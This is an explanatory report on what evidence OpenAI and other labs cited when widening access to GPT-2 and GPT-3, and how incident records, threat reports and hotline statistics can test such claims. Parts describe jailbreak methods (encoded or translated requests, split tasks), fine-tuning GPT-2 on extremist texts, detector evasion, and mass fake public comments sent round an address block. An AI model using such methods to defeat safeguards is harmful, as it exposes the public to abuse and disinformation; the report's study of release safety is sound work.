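# What evidence AI labs cited when widening access to text and image generators, and whether later incidents bore it out

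## How access is widened, and how a safety claim can be checked afterwards

Text and image generators are AI models that produce writing or pictures on request. Most of the companies that build them, usually called labs, first give a new model to their own staff and some invited testers, then let more people in over the following weeks or months. An access expansion is a decision to let more people use a model, or to let the same people use it with fewer restrictions. Since 2019, labs have usually said when expanding access why they thought it was safe, and outsiders can now compare those statements with what people went on to do. The comparison is difficult because how much outsiders can see after a release depends on the form of access, and few existing records of AI misuse were designed to test a particular lab's claim.

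### Forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a generative model. They run from fully closed models, which no outsider can use, through gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or an API, and downloadable models, to fully open ones.

Labs usually widen access in a few steps. A lab invites chosen users to a preview, and may then admit people in batches from a waiting list before letting anyone sign up. It can also open an API, an interface through which outside developers use a model that stays on the lab's servers. This extends access beyond the developers who sign up, because each of them can offer the model to customers the lab doesn't know. The largest step is to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the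 lab. Staged release means widening access one step at a time, by releasing successively larger models or admitting more groups of users, with a review between steps.

A lab can widen access by letting existing users do more, such as upload photographs of real people or fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists fine-tuning through an API as a separate level of access.

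While a model runs on the lab's servers, the lab can close an abuser's account, tighten a filter for every user at once or withdraw the model. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as letting the lab enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The lab loses these controls over a model once it publishes the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off many casual abusers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or reposted, and nobody has to install the developer's fixes. If a lab discovers that it was wrong about a hosted model, it can limit further damage, although pictures already in circulation stay there. It can't do this with published weights, so its evidence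 for releasing them has to hold against every method of altering the model that people think up later.

### What labs offer as evidence

Labs have backed decisions to widen access with seven main kinds of evidence. In recent years they have put much of it in system cards, where a lab reports a model's safety tests and known risks at release.

| Evidence | What the lab does | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
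| Outside studies | Lets researchers elsewhere examine the model, or people's reactions to its output, before the next step | Misuse that the researchers did not think of |
| Monitored use | Admits a small group and watches what they ask for | Behaviour of later users, who are more numerous and whom nobody has vetted |
| Filter tests | Measures how often a classifier (a separate system that labels requests or outputs as allowed or harmful) makes mistakes, or reports a violation rate, the share of a set of outputs that break the content policy | Harmful content that the policy or the test set does not cover |
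| Comparison with existing tools | Argues that the marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond what people can already do, is small | The sum of many small additions |
| Fine-tuning tests | Retrains its own model for a harmful purpose and measures how capable it becomes | Better data or methods in somebody else's hands |
| Refusal tests | Sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts refusals | Requests in other words |
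| Jailbreak tests | Has testers look for inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent | Attacks that take longer to find than the test lasted |

A single release often rests on several of these. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o for several months before its launch. They were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. The number of testers is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how many attacks exposed a flaw or how many of those flaws OpenAI then fixed.

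A good result on a refusal test is a poor guide to how a model will do on a jailbreak test, and vice versa. Refusal tests mostly use plain requests, whereas a jailbreak disguises the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples in which the attacker writes in Morse code, asks in Swahili, or splits a forbidden task into several innocent-looking questions. A model can refuse every plain request in a test and still comply when one is written in code. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, because one person can discover it and thousands can copy it.

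Comparing each release with existing tools can also hide a gradual rise in risk. The same report warns that small increases can add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 percent over the one before, each increase can seem negligible, but together they raise the risk by 63 percent. Some labs therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it.

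Of the seven, monitored use comes closest to ordinary conditions, because real users decide what to try. But according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), when the company began its GPT-3 service as a private beta, it reviewed proposed uses and capped how much each customer could generate. Such conditions limit what monitored use can show, because people behave differently under them and those most likely to cause trouble may not have applied.

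### Where the later record comes from

An incident is a documented case in which the use of a model caused harm or was an attempt to cause it. When a tester gets a generator to produce a forbidden picture, that is a demonstration, which shows that misuse is possible but not whether it is happening. Public records sometimes mix the two. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched one large database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the twelve matching entries were reports of safety tests.

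For hosted models, the most detailed source is the threat report, in which a lab describes misuse it found and stopped on its own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who it was, ban the accounts, and share the findings "when relevant". These reports can contain details no journalist could learn, such as what an attacker typed. But the lab chooses which cases to publish, and only from those it detected. A lab with a large investigations team will report more misuse than a careless one, and may look worse as a result. No comparable source exists for models with published weights, because the lab cannot see what people run on their own machines.

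The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American hotline for child sexual abuse material, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)* page. The 2025 figure is very misleading as a measure of what image generators produce. Amazon sent 1.1 million of that year's reports, without enough information for anyone to act on. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Amazon had ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025 after scanning its AI training data for known images of real victims. Amazon said none of the material was AI-generated, and many of the matches were false because the matching threshold was deliberately loose.

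Only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, though another 133,000 were too vague to sort. Company reports also undercount AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000.

Most of the incident counts in public debate come from two databases built from news coverage. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models search the day's news for incidents and for "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, and that the OECD does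 not independently verify the articles. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards. The tenfold gap comes from differences in definitions and method. One cause is that the monitor tends to file an article as a new event if it appears more than four days after the original news. For 2025, the researchers found 77 entries in the monitor that matched their question about self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained.

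Duplicates inflate incident counts, but many more cases are lost before they reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and the case has to fit its definitions. If each filter let through half the cases, one in 64 would be counted. The cases that are counted are also not typical. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising and controversial stories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event. Large, English-speaking companies also get more coverage,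 as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) observes, so comparing labs by number of incidents partly measures how well known they are.

Regulators and courts can demand internal documents and hear both sides, so their findings deserve more trust than a news report or a company's own account. But these findings are few and slow to arrive. A lawsuit is only an allegation until a court rules on it, and counts of suits filed don't show how the suits ended. Laws that require companies to report incidents don't make up for this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to publish the reports. California's law applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

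### Why a count of incidents settles little

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites totals from Stanford University's AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It interprets the rise as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety work. That may be true, but the totals aren't enough to establish it, because AI use also grew.

Counts of recorded abuse can't show whether an image generator became safer or more dangerous after wider release unless the share of abuse the lab detected is also known. In a hypothetical closed preview, users make 1 million pictures a month and the lab records 20 cases of abuse. After the lab opens the generator to everyone, users make 50 million pictures a month and the lab records 200 cases. Recorded cases have risen tenfold, but the recorded rate has fallen from 20 per million pictures to 4. If staff had time to catch half of all abuse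 during the preview but only one case in twenty afterwards, the true numbers are 40 and 4,000, and the true rate has doubled from 40 per million pictures to 80.

Attempts to estimate the missing denominator have produced suggestive results. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The bad replies rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. The estimate relies heavily on figures that OpenAI published about its own models and that the researchers extended to all other chatbots, so it is useful for the trend but not as an independent check on OpenAI. The researchers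 put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell at 59 percent, and left 32 percent unclassifiable.

The same method could not classify deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose what they use and nobody reports failed attempts.

A broader estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), by AIUC, which insures AI systems and has a commercial interest in the answer. It compares an index of incidents, built from news reports, lawsuits, account bans and hotline reports, with an index of usage. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents relative to usage fell by more than 80 percent between 2023 and 2025. This estimate rests on three yearly data points, and the incident index mixes very different kinds of data. The ratio fell less at OpenAI, where moderation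 actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The OECD notes on its incident monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if more articles were published about company earnings.

The number of recorded incidents can change even when behaviour doesn't. It can rise because more investigators are looking for abuse, or because a new rule requires more reporting. After a 2024 American law widened the duty to report child sex trafficking, platforms' reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the jump directly to the law. The number also depends on how much editors search for cases. Some of the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database (2026) added between February and April 2026 came from a targeted search of Balkan news sources for older cases it had missed.

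Even a well-documented incident may not be traceable to a model. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. When a scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Meta but not the tool that made the fake video. A downloaded model is even harder to identify once somebody has altered and renamed it. A lack of recorded incidents for one generator is therefore weak evidence that nobody abused it.

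Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. A person who makes a fake nude with a new generator might otherwise have used a rival's tool, or photo-editing software, or given up. The marginal risk of the release depends on how many such people would have given up, so it can be small even when there are many incidents, or large even when there are few. Timing helps a little. If a rare kind of abuse surges within days of an expansion and drops after the lab restricts the tool again, the release is the most likely cause. A lab that has published a model's weights can't restrict access again, so the second half of that test is unavailable.

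### Four verdicts

"No known incidents" counts in a lab's favour only if somebody was in a position to find them. The exact wording of the claim also matters. If a lab says its filter blocks 95 percent of forbidden requests, it has allowed for 500,000 failures in 10 million such requests, so one forbidden picture getting through does not refute the claim. Each claim can then receive one of four verdicts, illustrated here with invented cases.

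- *Borne out*: a source that could have exposed a failure was looking, and the claim held. A lab says its image tool will not depict a certain politician, and a year of determined attempts by fact-checkers yields no such picture.
- *Contradicted*: documented use includes the very harm that the claim ruled out. A lab says its chatbot will not write fraudulent emails, and police find thousands of them in a gang's chat history.
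- *Left untested by the record*: no available source would have revealed a failure. A lab says its downloadable model is no help in making poisons, and nobody can see what people ask it at home.
- *True but missed the harm that followed*: the claim held, and the damage came from somewhere else. A lab shows that its text model is poor at propaganda, and users fill online shops with fake reviews.

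## Outside studies before the release of GPT-2's weights

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full model. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, so a user could type an opening line and get a page or more of fairly coherent prose. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use such a tool to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. The staff anticipated these misuses but had not observed them. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

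The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI immediately published a version with 124 million parameters, then released the three larger versions over the next nine months.

| Parameters | Month of release in 2019 | Time in public before the final release | Average credibility score in the October survey (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Nine months | Not tested |
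| 355 million | May | Six months | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | Under three months | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | None | 6.91 |

Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, writes that some suspected a publicity stunt. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for "hinting about dangers without backing them up". That complaint was fair in February, and OpenAI spent the following months looking for evidence.

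OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger GPT-2 models under negotiated agreements. A Cornell team studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text, and the University of Oregon worked on bias. These studies were not fully independent, because OpenAI chose the partners and the Cornell and Middlebury researchers became co-authors of OpenAI's main account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access over an unflattering result. With GPT-2, at least, the partners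 reported unwelcome results and OpenAI published them.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran their survey in two rounds. In the first, a person picked the most readable of the stories GPT-2 produced, much as a propagandist would. In August OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. In the same post, OpenAI said that this and similar research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models" and announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model.

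The second round, in October, used stories that nobody had picked. OpenAI generated 300 with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and other extraneous text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale.

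OpenAI relied on these scores when it released the full model in November. The full model had scored only 0.19 points higher than one that was already public, and this made the company "more inclined" to publish it. The gap is certainly small. A point on this scale is one step on one of the three questions, so the same gap would appear if one reader in five had given one rating a single step higher.

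The difference wasn't statistically significant either, but 200 readers per model may be too few to detect a real difference. Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more respondents. They also noticed that the full model's advantage came mainly from its best stories. Nineteen readers gave it full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next model down. A gap of five readers is weak evidence, but the best stories matter more than the average because a propagandist can throw away the bad drafts.

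Small increases between versions also added up, and the full model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI could discount most of that rise because it had already released the 774-million-parameter version in August. Later open models again raised the question of how far such comparisons can justify a release.

The survey's main limitation is that it measured only whether people found one story on one subject credible, not whether they would share it, change their minds or act on it. Some of the answers are hard to interpret even as measures of credibility. No reader suggested that a machine had written the text, although one complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. A later study by Kreps and colleagues had less comforting results, according to the summary in *Large Language Model Safety* (2024). Readers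 found GPT-2's news at least as credible as human-written news.

### Extremist propaganda and the detector

The Middlebury researchers asked whether an extremist group could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four sets of texts. The white-supremacist set contained the manifestos of five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, and the jihadist set contained translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The Marxist-Leninist set included texts by Mao and Lenin, and the anarchist set drew on 22 issues of a radical magazine. The researchers then had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They fed the last sentence of the answer back in as a new prompt, did this three times, and joined the pieces into one longer text.

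Each fine-tuned copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its source texts, and a program that sorted the outputs by topic could largely separate the four ideologies. The outputs sometimes strayed from the intended ideology. The white-supremacist copy, for example, produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto sets out such arguments in order to rebut them. The study shows that fine-tuning could produce propaganda with a consistent ideology, but the researchers had not yet run their planned survey of readers, so the study doesn't show whether the propaganda would recruit anyone.

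OpenAI also built a classifier to detect GPT-2's writing. It was about 95 percent accurate on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, each around 360 words long. It would be much less useful on a real website, where most text comes from people. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and that the detector is wrong 5 percent of the time on both human and machine posts. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy, which would reduce the number of wrongly flagged posts in this example to about ten.

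Even the 95 percent depended on favourable conditions. Accuracy varied with the method used to pick each next word, and it fell on short texts and after fine-tuning. The accuracy of an earlier, simpler OpenAI detector dropped to 76 percent when the company fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team found that Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, recognised few texts from fine-tuned models as machine-written. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so the team argued that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

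OpenAI acknowledged that the detector wasn't accurate enough to work alone and that platforms would also need human judgement and metadata, such as a message's timestamp and the sender's account. It added that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

### Watching for misuse

The propaganda study and the detector's error rate were reasons for caution. In favour of release, OpenAI could cite useful applications, such as programs that complete computer code or correct grammar, and a fourth finding, that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the staff found people discussing misuse, but the discussion had died down by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. Some discussed spam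 and phishing, but the staff saw nobody writing code for either.

That is decent evidence about amateurs who plan in public, but it is very weak evidence about states and organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that such groups are hard to observe and that OpenAI knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. This was a serious gap, given that the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard had argued in February that the most likely abuser was a foreign power with about $100,000 to spend on expanding its existing disinformation campaigns (Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*).

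The timing of OpenAI's monitoring further weakened the finding. The full model was not public at any point in the nine months of monitoring, and for the first three months only the smallest model was. OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became "more reliable and coherent". By that reasoning, seeing little misuse of weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one.

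### Whether withholding the model still made a difference

OpenAI also argued that other people could build GPT-2 anyway, which didn't depend on the model being harmless. The lab had conceded this in February, when it hoped only to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give researchers time for a discussion. Howard estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and expected the first replication to take at least a couple of months.

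He was roughly right. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own 1.5-billion-parameter version on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He changed his mind after talking to researchers. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version of that size. They had no earlier experience with language models and used about $50,000 of cloud computing provided by Google. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of their tests. They wanted to show how little protection secrecy gave, and argued that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

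Of OpenAI's arguments, the claim that others could replicate GPT-2 was the most clearly borne out. By August, before the final release, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. The Brown model also weakens the objection about timing, because the public had a model of similar strength for about the last two months of OpenAI's monitoring. However, that is still a short time to notice a new kind of spam.

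This argument has limits, because replication made OpenAI's refusal less useful but did not make the model any safer. Replication also depended partly on OpenAI's own conduct. Howard pointed out that the hard part of a technology is often showing that it can be done, and OpenAI's February announcement had shown that. Restraint did spread to some extent. The developers of Grover also released their models in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face held back some of its own. But one group willing to publish was enough to undo the effect of this restraint.

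Critics disagreed about what the delay had achieved. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release hadn't been particularly useful because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent for later models.

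### What happened afterwards

The best-documented test of GPT-2 on a real institution used the smallest model, shortly before the final release. Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, ran it after learning how much weight advocacy groups give to the US government's public consultations. According to Harvard University's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he wanted to show federal agencies how easily somebody could flood them with fake responses.

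*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how Weiss submitted computer-generated comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on comments from earlier Medicaid consultations and used it to generate about 179,000 new ones. He read some 2,000 and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop submitted these between 26 and 30 October 2019, and they made up 55.3 percent of all the comments received. The website stopped accepting submissions from the laptop's address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

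Weiss then showed a sample of his comments, mixed with genuine ones, to 108 people who had passed a test on more obvious examples. They classified 49.63 percent correctly, about the same as chance. He told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them, so this was a demonstration rather than an incident.

Weiss's study nevertheless exposes a weakness in OpenAI's plan. The company released the models in order of size because it assumed the smaller ones were safer, but the model it published on the first day could fool people after some fine-tuning and an afternoon or two of sorting its output. The task was easy because the comments were short and rather formulaic, and half of those Weiss read were still too poor to use. It was also possible to fake comments in bulk without GPT-2. In 2017, programs that swapped synonyms produced more than 21 million of the 22 million comments on a plan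 to repeal rules on internet traffic. Researchers could identify those comments by their repeated phrases, a method that would not have worked on Weiss's. A later legal study, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, concluded that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time".

How much people misused GPT-2 after November 2019 is much harder to establish, because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and a spam campaign written with GPT-2 would have looked like any other. OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse may well have been accurate about what its staff had seen, but the record does not show whether it was a good guide to what people would do with the full model.

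Misuse of later, better generators can't fill this gap. *Large Language Model Safety* cites research that linked the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's far more capable 2022 chatbot, to a substantial increase in machine-written articles on news websites, especially small ones. That is consistent with what OpenAI wrote about GPT-2, because it had predicted more misuse as text improved, but it doesn't prove the predictions right in detail. After two years of running GPT-3 and other hosted models, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

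OpenAI later accepted part of its critics' view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, describes GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and attributes this to an old belief that AI would suddenly leap to human-level ability. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led the company's policy research, rejected this account. According to Nolan, he replied that nobody had based the decision on such a belief, that OpenAI had shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since OpenAI was defending a faster way of releasing models and Brundage his own work.

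Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and had moved to its rival Anthropic by 2024, was more critical of himself. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, because a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Willison noted in another post that training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch by then took 90 minutes and cost about $20.

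## Monitored use before the end of the GPT-3 waiting list

OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies of GPT-2. On 11 June 2020, it released the next model, GPT-3, through an API instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons in its launch post, *OpenAI API*: the company needed revenue, few organisations could afford to run so large a model, and an API would let it cut off applications that turned out to be harmful. It admitted that it could not foresee every consequence, so it began with a private beta, open only to users it had approved.

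OpenAI manually vetted developers on the waiting list before giving them access to GPT-3, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. Developers with access could experiment, but they needed a second approval before offering an application to others. *Going live*, a chapter from a Packt guide for developers, explains that this rule applied to any application with more than five users, including colleagues, and that OpenAI could revoke the access of anyone who ignored it.

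For the second check, applicants filled in an OpenAI form about their customers, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and their plans for preventing abuse. They also had to film their app handling several inputs, at least one irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI usually replied within two working days. It gave each app a quota of tokens, the word fragments in which it measures and bills text. Its reviewers were most wary of open-ended apps, which let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts.

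By March 2021, VentureBeat reported, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in its private beta, and more than 300 applications were producing 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI had vetted the developers, but not the far larger number of people who used their applications.

### AI Dungeon

One of these applications was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the Utah start-up Latitude. The player types any action, and the model writes what happens next. It came out in late 2019 and had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. The game first ran on an older OpenAI model, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says the serious trouble began with the switch to GPT-3.

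In early 2021 Latitude and OpenAI learned that some players were creating sexual stories about children. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, described the episode in a 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Sometimes the player began the sexual content and sometimes the model did. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd", a category that also included stories about adults.

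Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Latitude first noticed such stories. Techdirt reports that a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected them and that OpenAI then told Latitude to act. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it saw players publishing them and approached OpenAI. The case is good evidence for OpenAI's monitoring only if Techdirt is right, and even then the monitoring worked only after the API had been running for more than half a year.

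Latitude responded quickly and clumsily. It says OpenAI gave it very little time to build its own filter, and that the alternative was OpenAI's filter, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. On 26 April Latitude began testing a filter that stopped stories over phrases as harmless as "eight-year-old laptop". It automatically banned innocent players, some of them for text the model had written. Latitude had fine-tuned its version of the model on unsafe material it had failed to screen out, and it says OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. Latitude's staff also read private stories to check them, which infuriated players, and the company stopped this in August.

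Some players left, and Utah Business reported that the chat server of a planned rival, NovelAI, grew from no members to more than 6,000 within days. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI did not control. Many of those who left objected to strangers reading their stories, not to the ban on child abuse material. But if some of them went on to write such material, OpenAI could no longer detect it. A fall in recorded misuse after a crackdown can therefore mean that some of the misuse has moved elsewhere.

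The AI Dungeon incident came half a year before open sign-up, so it cannot count as a result of that change. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it decided to open sign-up.

### What OpenAI cited in November 2021

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list, so that any developer in a supported country could sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) announced this in *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist* and attributed it to "safety progress". It cited four main improvements:

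- the Instruct models, versions of GPT-3 that follow people's instructions more closely
- a free content filter for developers
- the review of applications before they went live
- monitoring for misuse

Instruct models may be less likely to produce abusive content that nobody asked for, as GPT-3 had in AI Dungeon. But a model that follows instructions well is also more useful to people with bad intentions. The filter mostly helped honest developers, because OpenAI's review form had listed filtering as only one of several precautions an applicant could take, and a spammer had no reason to take it.

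Application review was a more serious obstacle, and it remained after the waiting list ended. Newcomers could now experiment freely but still needed permission to launch. This was not obvious at the time, and OpenAI did not reply when IT Pro asked whether it would keep reviewing each project. Review also depended on developers telling the truth about their plans, and OpenAI had only its monitoring to catch those who lied or never applied.

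The announcement listed OpenAI's safeguards but gave no figures on misuse or on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had closed, how long it had taken to find them or how much harmful text its filter missed.

OpenAI was more candid about adult content, which it banned because its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". Adler recalls that the company banned erotica after months of debate, chiefly because users were forming intense emotional attachments to chatbots and it had no tools to manage this safely. These explanations differ somewhat but are compatible. Either way, the ban is the best sign that the beta influenced the terms of the wider release, because OpenAI prohibited a whole category of content after seeing a problem among real users that it could not solve.

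OpenAI did not apply the same standard when it later relaxed the rule. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults because the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems. Adler objected that Altman had provided little evidence of this.

### What the monitoring had found

OpenAI gave a fuller account in March 2022, more than three months after the waiting list ended, in a review of lessons from the API. It said it had ended the list "after building more confidence in our ability to effectively detect and respond to misuse" and had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3.

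Since GPT-2, OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation, and it had added malware to its concerns when it released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Its staff found a much wider range of abuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer.

This finding is more credible because OpenAI had first designed its detection around the risks it expected. If its staff had found only what they were looking for, disinformation would have dominated the results. But they could count only the abuse they caught, and spam is easier to catch than propaganda because a spammer has to send thousands of similar messages. A propagandist who generates three articles a day looks much like an ordinary copywriter. GPT-3 was also capable of producing propaganda. VentureBeat cites demonstrations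 in which the Middlebury Institute used it to produce extremist text and a Georgetown University group used it to produce disinformation. So there was probably less political disinformation than OpenAI had feared, but monitoring can't show how much less.

The review also describes a pilot study of longer GPT-3 outputs with a small number of customers. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It found that the caps had "little effect on policy violations", and came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

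The pilot provides some of the most useful evidence in this review because it tested a particular safeguard, length limits, and OpenAI changed its mind as a result. The evidence is still thin, since the company published no numbers and the few customers in the pilot are unlikely to have included a propaganda outfit. It gives good reason to doubt that length limits did much among ordinary customers, but it is weaker evidence that they would have failed to hinder a determined propagandist.

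The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no estimate of how many abusers it had missed. It is also unclear whether an "actor" was a developer or someone using a developer's application, so dividing the figure by the number of developers would not give a rate of abuse. The review combines the private beta with the first months of open sign-up, so readers cannot use it to check whether misuse rose once anyone could join, which would be the most obvious test of the decision.

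A monitored beta can also show how fast a company responds to misuse. OpenAI conceded that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy, but it didn't say how long. AI Dungeon may have been one such case, since Latitude recalls that OpenAI changed its content policy in response. The review doesn't mention the game, although it involved the most serious misuse of GPT-3 publicly known at the time.

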